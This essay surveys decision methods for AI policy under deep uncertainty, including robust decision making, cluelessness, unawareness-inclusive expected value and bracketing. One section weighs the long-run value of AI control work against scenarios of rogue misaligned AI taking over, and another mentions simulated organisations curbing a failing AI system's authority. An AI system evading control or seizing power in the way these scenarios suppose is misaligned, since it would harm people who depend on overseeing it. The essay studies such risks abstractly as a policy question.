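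Signposts can also mislead. Suppose the developer still advances in tested stages but has planned when to switch. It speeds up after good results, which raises its payoff from 80 to 90 if safety is easy, and changes course if a rival gets close, which raises its payoff in that case from 30 to 45. If safety is hard, however, there is a chance q that the tests wrongly indicate safety and the developer speeds up and causes a catastrophe. This lowers its expected payoff in that case from 50 to 50(1 − q). The chance of a close rival is still 0.2. If the probability that safety is hard is 0.2, the switches are worthwhile as long as q is below 90%. If that probability is 0.5, q must be below 24%. Whether the adaptive plan is better therefore still depends on the disputed probability that safety is hard, unless the tests are reliable enough for either estimate.

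### Is "good enough" a good enough rule?

The simulations show how each plan performs, but decision-makers still need a rule for choosing one. Many researchers in this field recommend robust satisficing. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, the psychologist Barry Schwartz and two colleagues describe it as asking what outcome would be good enough, then picking the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad question both parts of this rule.

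They ask how anyone can tell which set of circumstances is widest without relying on probabilities. An analyst who counts futures gives each one the same weight. In the toy model, allowing for a sixteenfold speed-up adds 12 futures, and the moratorium fails in all 12. This raises its failure rate from 44% to 55%, although nobody has learned anything new about the world.

One defence is to measure the range of probability assignments that the evidence allows, instead of counting futures. Weights on futures behave like probabilities because exactly one future will happen. But defenders of imprecise probabilities hold that no assignment in the range is the correct one. If so, the share of assignments that favour a policy is not the probability that the policy is right.

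Mogensen and Thorstad think this may answer the objection, though they are unsure how many people it will persuade. Researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. Mogensen and Thorstad also think the objection is harder to answer when analysts count futures directly, as RDM studies usually do.

Some comparisons don't depend on how anyone weights the futures. If the 30 or so futures in which the updated water plan was too expensive were all among the 120 in which the original plan was too expensive, the updated plan is at least as likely to meet the cost goal, whatever probabilities one assigns to the futures. A report that gives only the two totals doesn't show whether the futures overlap in this way.

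The other question is why anyone should settle for good enough when a better option is available. Herbert Simon proposed satisficing for people who meet their options one at a time, such as house buyers, who can save a lot of effort by taking the first acceptable house. RDM analysts compare policies side by side, so they save no effort by ignoring that one is better. Read literally, the rule could even permit a climate policy that is satisfactory in most futures when another would cut emissions further in all of them. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating satisfactory performance as a minimum requirement, so that other considerations can rule out such a policy.

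They also defend robust satisficing by comparing it to a voting system, with each probability assignment in the range as a voter. Under Starr's criterion, each voter chooses only the action it ranks highest, so staging beat full speed by 62% to 38% over the developer's range of probabilities. But if staging is split into two versions with slightly different timetables, each best over 31% of the range, full speed wins even though support for staging has not changed. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar options don't take votes from each other.

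This defence requires a standard of acceptability that doesn't depend on which other options are available. RDM studies usually define acceptable performance as low regret, which does depend on them, so Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard instead. RDM's founders chose regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight, but Mogensen and Thorstad consider vote-splitting the more serious problem. They add that a fixed standard is better suited to catastrophes, since the planet becoming uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

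However, the choice can depend on the standard the developer sets. If the developer requires an expected value of at least 50, staging is acceptable over the whole range and full speed over 73% of it. If the developer requires 65, full speed is acceptable over 23% of the range and staging over none, so the recommendation reverses. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that even if approval voting is better than voting for a single favourite, some other method that needs no such standard may be better still. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing, and conclude only that the rule deserves more work.

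Experience can't settle the question yet because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, these tools are recent and the policies they inform will have effects for decades or longer. Studies evaluating RDM look at how people use the tools, not at how the resulting decisions turn out.

### Applications to AI

These methods have been proposed for society-wide policy on advanced AI, but there appear to be no results from a full RDM analysis. RAND names water, energy and coastal resilience as areas where it uses RDM. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions, and that experts should work with the public on plans that can cope with surprises. This is a general argument for the approach, and the abstract does not mention AI.

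*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments draw up a broad set of AI scenarios and list the capabilities they would need in each. Because they could not afford everything on the list, it recommends giving priority to capabilities that are useful in many futures or provide cheap protection against the worst ones. The paper suggests using robust decision making (RDM) to choose among them, and reviewing the choices whenever events pass a signpost agreed in advance.

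*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two possible signposts. Planners would have to revise any scenario that assumed slow progress if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automated more than half of AI research. Outsiders could test for the first by giving a system such projects. The second would be harder to check because it depends on companies' internal records and on what counts as automated.

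Other proposals would simulate governments, companies and users as separate agents and run tens of thousands of futures. Many research groups might then adapt the same basic model, which would save effort but could lead them all to make the same mistake.

Researchers have produced results on narrower problems. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked for ways to reduce three harms that generative AI could cause in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For political manipulation, members of the public had suggested measures that the researchers reduced to 31, such as requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI. These can be combined in about two billion ways. A genetic algorithm explored the combinations, using the score

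F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is public support, and the weights α, β and γ express how much each matters. To estimate M, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A model adjusted to match ratings by members of the public then judged how severe and widespread the harm still seemed.

With equal weights, the algorithm chose only a few cheap and popular measures. With more weight on reducing harm, it chose many more. Barnett and colleagues stress that they measured perceived harm, not actual harm. Their method is nearly the reverse of RDM, because it tested a vast number of policies against only three stories for each harm. It could help a government find promising measures, but it can't show whether they would work in very different futures.

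*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulated an organisation that gives an AI system more authority as evidence of its reliability improves and less when its behaviour deteriorates. Compared with simpler rules that had the same information, this policy reduced reliance on a failing system without permanently giving up the benefits of a good one. But the researchers specified the possible kinds of AI behaviour in advance, which a government facing a new kind of system could not do.

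### Why AI is harder to simulate than water

There is no trusted model of how advanced AI will affect society. Hydrologists have long records of rain and river flow, and Robalino and Lempert could at least check their model against fifty years of economic history. A model of superintelligence can't be checked against any such record, so its futures can only be as varied as the modellers' ideas. A policy might succeed in every one of 10,000 runs because they all contain the same error.

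Defenders of RDM can reply that they use models to trace the consequences of assumptions, so the models don't need to predict correctly. This is fair when the result is a warning. The toy model is far too simple to forecast anything, but it still shows why faster research makes slow inspections dangerous. The reply is weaker when the result is an assurance that a policy is safe. Using several quite different models would help, as long as the people who built them disagreed about something important.

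Rivals who respond to the policy cause further problems. RAND handled unpredictable human behavior in a study of terrorism insurance, which Lempert and colleagues also describe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress guaranteed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to continue. The answer depended on how much a future Congress would pay to property owners without insurance. Two government agencies assumed that it would pay nothing and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND tested figures from 0 to 100% and found that the guarantee would save money at almost any level above zero.

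A range like this works less well when the policy changes how people behave. If modellers give a rival the same range of chances of cheating on a moratorium with or without inspectors, the model includes the benefit of catching cheats but not of deterring them. Modellers can instead let the rival choose its own response, as the simulated energy producers did. But those producers were only looking for a good deal, whereas a rival may study the policy to defeat it. If it knows that a fourfold speed-up in research will bring in permanent inspectors, it has a reason to conceal the speed-up.

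Finally, some failures would leave nobody able to try again. The water agency could accept a plan that failed in 25 of 200 futures because failure meant higher costs, which it could try to reduce at the next review. Few people would accept a plan that ended in human extinction in 25 of 200 plausible futures without first asking how likely those futures were, and answering that question requires the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid.

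Adaptive policies also need time to change. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends designing AI policies from the outset so that governments can revise them or roll them back, but warns that early measures can set a course that is hard to correct through later regulation. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that AI systems may change abruptly and the effects may spread quickly to other systems. Suppose regulators review the evidence every six months, and a warning sign appears at a random moment, three months before a disaster. The next review comes before the disaster in half of cases. If regulators then need two months to act, they finish in time in only one case in six.

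More frequent reviews would improve those odds, but they would not protect against a failure that gives no warning. That protection has to be in place from the start. A developer could therefore adopt some precautions permanently, such as never publishing the weights of its most dangerous models, and wait for later evidence only on decisions where it could survive a mistake.

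## Consequences nobody has foreseen

Even a permanent precaution may have effects that nobody included in the simulation. A developer that never publishes its most dangerous weights keeps them away from terrorists. It may also help one company gain lasting power over everyone else, or change the distant future in some way nobody has thought of. If such effects could outweigh everything the developer can foresee, it is hard to see how it could use expected values, regret or option value to decide what to do.

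### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that an action's foreseeable effects are a tiny part of its total effects, so anyone who judges actions by their total effects has almost no basis for judging them.

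Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many cases of this kind are less troubling than they look. Helping someone across a road delays a driver by a few seconds, which may change which children he later has, and one of them could become a tyrant. But refusing to help could also produce a tyrant. If both choices are equally likely to do so, the chances cancel out, however terrible the tyrant would be, and helping is better because it benefits the person crossing. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness.

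In complex cases, there are systematic reasons to expect good effects and systematic reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets save children's lives by preventing malaria, but they may make the next generation larger, or smaller if parents choose to have fewer children. Either change could be good or bad in the long run. Slowing AI development gives safety researchers more time, but it may let a careless rival catch up. Nobody has grounds to assume that such considerations balance exactly.

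Andreas Mogensen combined complex cluelessness with imprecise probabilities in *Maximal Cluelessness*. If the defensible probabilities range widely enough, a charity that prevents malaria will have the higher expected value under some of them, and a charity that grants wishes to sick children will have it under others. Under maximality, one of the permissive rules discussed earlier, a donor who cares about all the consequences may then choose either.

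This also affects the formula that Thorstad borrowed for discounting noisy forecasts, which assumed a starting expectation of zero. Zero seems right in simple cases, but in a complex case any starting expectation from −4 to +4 might be defensible. If D is 0.01 and the forecast is that action A is better than action B by 100, the discounted forecast is 1. The forecaster adds 99% of her starting expectation to that, which gives a range from about −3 to +5.

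### The argument from unawareness

This forecaster at least knows what she is comparing, but the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues in a series of posts that people who try to improve the distant future often don't. Some possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone. We have thought of others only under vague headings, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which cover futures of very different value. He counts both as unawareness, a broader use of the word than the earlier definition. A later summary, DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), sets out the argument in three premises.

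The normative premise sets a condition for preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, which means counting everyone affected, anywhere and at any time. We must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the preferred action the higher expected value. A rule of thumb in its favour does not meet this condition.

According to the conceptual premise, if we understand the consequences of two actions too coarsely, we have no grounds for expecting the idealised self to rank the first above, below or level with the second. We should not then invent a precise expected value or force ourselves to make a best guess.

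The empirical premise is that our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions. It follows that impartial concern for the whole future never justifies preferring one action to another.

DiGiovanni holds that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. But DiGiovanni's conclusion is drastic for anyone who supports AI safety mainly because of its effect on future generations.

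DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unforeseen effects will cancel out the way they do when someone helps a stranger across the road, because discovering a new consequence ought to change our view of those still undiscovered. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds learns that public sympathy for AI systems might help misaligned ones take over. She may suspect that she has missed other dangers too, or think that she has now found the main one, and nothing guarantees that these two considerations have equal weight. The consequences that occur to us are also a biased sample. People who are keen to act tend to think of benefits, timid people tend to think of dangers, and everyone is influenced by what they happen to read and whom they talk to.

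A reader, Robi Rahman, answered that if new information breaks the symmetry, we can adjust our estimates in the direction it indicates. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and that the overall adjustment is unclear. DiGiovanni's reply works only for people who already accept imprecise probabilities, because someone willing to average over the possible biases will get a single number, perhaps one close to zero.

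### Expected value with unawareness included

To compare actions despite all this, DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, defines an "unawareness-inclusive expected value". The planner lists the possibilities she knows of and adds a catch-all for everything else. She divides each into more specific scenarios and gives each scenario w a value V(w). Since the evidence does not fix how likely the scenarios are, she considers a whole set P of probability assignments. For each assignment p, she calculates

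EVₚ(A) = the sum over all scenarios w of p(w, given A) × V(w)

The unawareness-inclusive expected value of A is the set of all these results, one for each p in P. Suppose a misaligned AI that takes over will either fill space with paperclips, an outcome worth 0, or leave people 1% of the reachable universe, an outcome worth 10. If the probability of the paperclips could be anything from 20% to 80%, the expected value of a takeover is the range from 2 to 8.

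One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every assignment in the set. So if A's expected value minus B's ranges from −3 to +5, neither is better. They are not equal either, because if A improved by half a point, the range would become −2.5 to +5.5 and neither would be better. To show that A is better, the planner would have to raise the bottom of the original range by more than 3.

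The planner must compare the two actions under the same assignment each time. A might be worth 10 to 30 and B 9 to 29, depending on the assignment. These ranges overlap almost completely, but A is still better if it is worth one point more than B under every assignment. So uncertainty about how good the future will be doesn't change which action is better, as long as it affects both actions equally.

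### Whether to work on AI control

DiGiovanni applies his method to AI control, meaning safeguards intended to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. He considers four long-run outcomes: rogue AI systems take over, benevolent people lock in their values, malevolent people lock in theirs, or something else happens. The net effect of control work is the change in each outcome's probability times that outcome's value, summed over all four.

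On his scale, a future run by rogue AI is worth between 0 and 1, and one run by benevolent people between 0.2 and 2. Suppose control work makes a rogue takeover two percentage points less likely. One of those points goes to benevolent people, 0.1 to malevolent people and 0.9 to other outcomes. If these four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the net effect is

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

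If the future run by benevolent people is worth only 0.2, the net effect becomes −0.0122. The break-even value is 1.42, well inside DiGiovanni's range. The table shows this comparison and two others that make different assumptions about the rest.

| What is uncertain | Favourable case | Net effect | Unfavourable case | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future run by benevolent people | 2, against 0.7 for rogue AI | +0.0058 | 0.2, against 0.7 for rogue AI | −0.0122 |
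| Effect of control work on the chance of a rogue takeover | Falls by 0.5 points | +0.0005 | Rises by 0.5 points | −0.0045 |
| Where 0.2 points taken from rogue AI go | All to benevolent people | +0.0010 | 0.04 to benevolent people, 0.16 to other outcomes | −0.0003 |

The first row covers doubts about the target. People might reflect less than AI systems before fixing their values for good, or turn out to be unusually stubborn about philosophy. The other two rows cover effects that could make a measure fail even if its target is right. Control measures, for instance, might make companies complacent, or affect the race between them in a way that leads to war with new weapons.

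DiGiovanni admits that he made the numbers up. His point is that nobody has the evidence to narrow the ranges. But the conclusion depends entirely on how wide they are. The unfavourable case in the first row assumes that a future run by benevolent people would be worth less than a third as much as one run by rogue AI, which many people would rule out. Greaves and MacAskill, whom he quotes, doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which AI safety work saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often such work could backfire. Neither side has a record of similar decisions that it could use to justify its range.

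### Whether option value escapes

Keeping options open may let a developer deal with a problem it couldn't foresee, but Buhler argues in an essay in his series *On Cluelessness* that the long-run effects of doing so are also hard to foresee. Preserving options benefits the distant future only if later people use them to improve it, and by enough to outweigh any harm done in preserving them. Whether they will do so depends on how they treat digital minds, what they do in space, and other matters that nobody understands well. A policy might also fail to preserve the options it was meant to protect.

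Doubts about whether survival is good still matter if we give up on preventing extinction and concentrate on preventing bad forms of lock-in, or on making later generations wiser and richer. Almost any policy that affects lock-in also affects the chance of extinction. And someone who can't tell whether it is good for our descendants to exist has little reason to think it good to give them more power.

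Buhler's post *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (2025) questioned the judgement calls behind longtermist beliefs. In a discussion with Buhler, a reader defended option value, arguing that extinction removes every chance to correct mistakes, while survival preserves the capacity to solve new problems. The reader saw preserving that capacity as a principled way out of paralysis that required no claim about total welfare across the cosmos. Buhler replied that it does require one, because to someone who cares impartially about welfare, the capacity is worth having only if people will eventually use it to make things better overall. People could value the capacity for its own sake, but they would then have to explain why it matters regardless of how the people who have it treat everyone else.

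The disputed premise is that future agents with more options will, on balance, use them well. In the earlier example, a planner chooses between adopting a compromise worth 60 and letting later people try to pick the better arrangement for governing space. If she can say only that they would be right between 40% and 80% of the time, waiting is worth between 40 and 80, so she can't rank it against the compromise.

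Trusting one's own later judgement doesn't fully solve the problem either. DiGiovanni describes a planner who could do research now so that she can later choose an action that is better than inaction under every assignment. Suppose that without the research, she would choose an action worth −3 under one assignment and +5 under another, compared with inaction. With the research, she would choose one worth +1 and +2 respectively. The research leaves her four points better off under the first assignment and three worse off under the second, so she has no clear reason to do it. As with the two urns, this happens because her later choice depends on the whole set of assignments.

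Buhler suggests a discovery that would rescue the case for survival, though nobody has made it. If harmful civilisations tended to destroy themselves before industrialising, our having passed that stage would be evidence that our civilisation will do more good than harm, even if we could not foresee exactly how.

These objections apply to option value as a means of improving the whole future. A government that wants to keep its citizens safe for the next thirty years has a much narrower aim. It knows a fair amount about the dangers and has seen many earlier technologies go wrong, so it can still have good reason to test a system before releasing it, but it can't assume that this reason holds for the next million years.

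### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as possible, ran a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it attracted 76 essays. The three judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, awarded several prizes but said they had not significantly changed their minds.

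Michael Dickens, whose essay made the shortlist, argued that people should act as if they had precise probabilities, even if they rarely state them. His main objection is that unawareness affects every decision. Nobody can list all the ways that eating a sandwich might kill them, yet people eat sandwiches. He places dice rolls, elections and the distant future on a single scale of predictability, and sees no justification for drawing a line across it. Mathematicians can often tell that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, so he thinks people can have good reasons they can't spell out. He also expects unknown effects to cancel out on average.

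DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree but thinks there is a principled threshold, which a decision crosses when the ranking of options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Any sensible way of filling in the details favours eating the sandwich, but he thinks sensible people could fill in the details of AI policy in ways that lead to opposite conclusions. He also doubts that success at forecasting near-term events shows much about anyone's ability to judge an action's total consequences.

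It is still unclear where real decisions cross that threshold. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler suggests starting with a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe and have no other effects. Almost everyone would agree that pressing it is worse than not pressing it. One could then add realistic uncertainties a few at a time and see when the preference becomes arbitrary. The empirical premise covers every pair of actions, so it is false as it stands if any real decision comes before that point.

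*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats part of the problem as a shortage of thinking time. A planner may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply. West argues that such unawareness can be bounded and estimated, which would give the planner a reason to stop thinking at some point and act. This seems most useful for implications of facts the planner already has, and it is less clear how it would help with a discovery in physics that nobody has made.

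Acting on a best guess always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the guess. If A's advantage over B could be anywhere from −3 to +5, someone who settles on the midpoint prefers A by 1, someone who settles on −2 prefers B, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Anyone who claims to have a best guess about all consequences must also take all of them into account. DiGiovanni points out that this means weighing as many strange and speculative considerations as possible, instead of ignoring them and carrying on with a familiar AI safety project. The next such consideration could easily reverse the choice.

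### Whether the standard is too high

Another entrant accepted most of what DiGiovanni says about our ignorance but rejected the normative premise. A poor chess player who has no idea what a grandmaster would do can still have good reason to prefer a move that protects her king. People also choose careers without asking what an idealised self would think. The entrant argued that a preference is justified if it rests on the best available evidence and careful reasoning, and no known objection defeats it.

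This fits how people normally talk about reasons. But protecting the king is a good rule in chess because players who follow it have won many games, whereas nobody has seen how civilisations turn out after a million years. A developer that adopts the lower standard could say that it acted responsibly on the evidence it had. But it could no longer claim that its choice was likely to make the whole future better, which was the reason for comparing long-run futures.

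Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that some preferences are justified even under DiGiovanni's own assumptions. The developer's earlier choices illustrate his argument. Tossing a coin between full speed and tested stages has an expected value of 81 − 65p, where p is the probability that safety is hard. That is one point more than the half-hearted testing programme for every value of p, so the developer is justified in preferring the coin toss.

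Thornley argues that people should rule out actions that are not best under any probability assignment and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, called the argument neat but thought that being best under at least one assignment was very thin support for an action. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI laboratory might be best under one assignment and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He also doubted that people could tell in practice which actions are best under some assignment, or that they must prefer to randomise.

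Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects to the demand for unanimity. If 999 assignments favour A and one favours B, DiGiovanni's rule treats the pair as unranked, just as if opinion were evenly split. Vinding prefers degrees of justification, and one of his formulas is

degree to which A is preferable = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

where the midpoints and half-widths are those of each action's range of expected values. If A ranges from 2 to 10 and B from 1 to 7, the degree is (6 − 4)/(4 + 3), or about 0.29. He suggests that research and flexible resources might do well by such a measure, which would restore some of the case for option value. However, if the lowest defensible value for A is −4 instead of 2, the degree falls to −0.1 and the preference reverses. Clifton thinks that the edges of these ranges are hopelessly fuzzy in practice.

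### Setting some effects aside

Bracketing, which Kollin and colleagues proposed in 2025, allows people to set aside the consequences they can't assess and decide on the basis of the rest. For example, a donor can fund bed nets because they will protect children from malaria, and set aside the nets' long-run effects, which give her no usable reason for or against. She doesn't have to assume that those effects cancel out.

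Bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences one can't assess, gives different results depending on how the consequences are grouped. Suppose an AI company could release a medical system early. Patients would gain 2. The release would also make one good distant future less likely, a loss of 6, and its other distant effects could be worth anything from −20 to +20. If the company treats all the distant effects as one group, their total ranges from −26 to +14, so it sets the whole group aside, counts only the patients' gain and releases the system. If it sets aside only the effects it can't assess, it is left with a net loss of 4 and should not release the system. A defender of bracketing has to explain why one grouping is better than the other.

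The pseudonymous entrant Impartial Partially, who shared second prize with Vinding, proposed asking how each person would be affected and counting only the clear answers. Suppose a policy is certain to take 1 from Ann. It will also give 10 to either Bob or Cara and take 2 from the other, but nobody has any idea which of them will gain. The effects on Bob and Cara are each unclear, so under this proposal only Ann's loss counts and the company should reject the policy. Yet the three together are certain to gain 7. A rule based on the largest group with a clear total would accept the policy.

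Mogensen raised a further difficulty, which is that the result can depend on how we pick people out. If the company describes the other two as "whoever gains" and "whoever loses", both effects become clear and the policy is again better by 7. Aldred and Tremlett also quote DiGiovanni's doubt that the best-motivated forms of bracketing would give much guidance. A donation for bed nets seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we still can't tell how those effects balance.

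Where bracketing gives an answer, it will probably favour people alive today. For the timing of superintelligence, this would mean returning to something like Bostrom's calculation for existing people, which accepts a far higher risk of extinction than a calculation that counts future generations. Someone who cares about those generations may find it hard to accept that being unsure how to help them is a reason to leave them out.

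A developer could instead rely on moral reasons that don't depend on total consequences. It doesn't need to forecast the next million years to refuse to lie to inspectors or to expose strangers to serious danger without their consent. But the possibility of a very large future doesn't make these reasons stronger, and they may not settle how long a pause should last or who should govern superintelligence.
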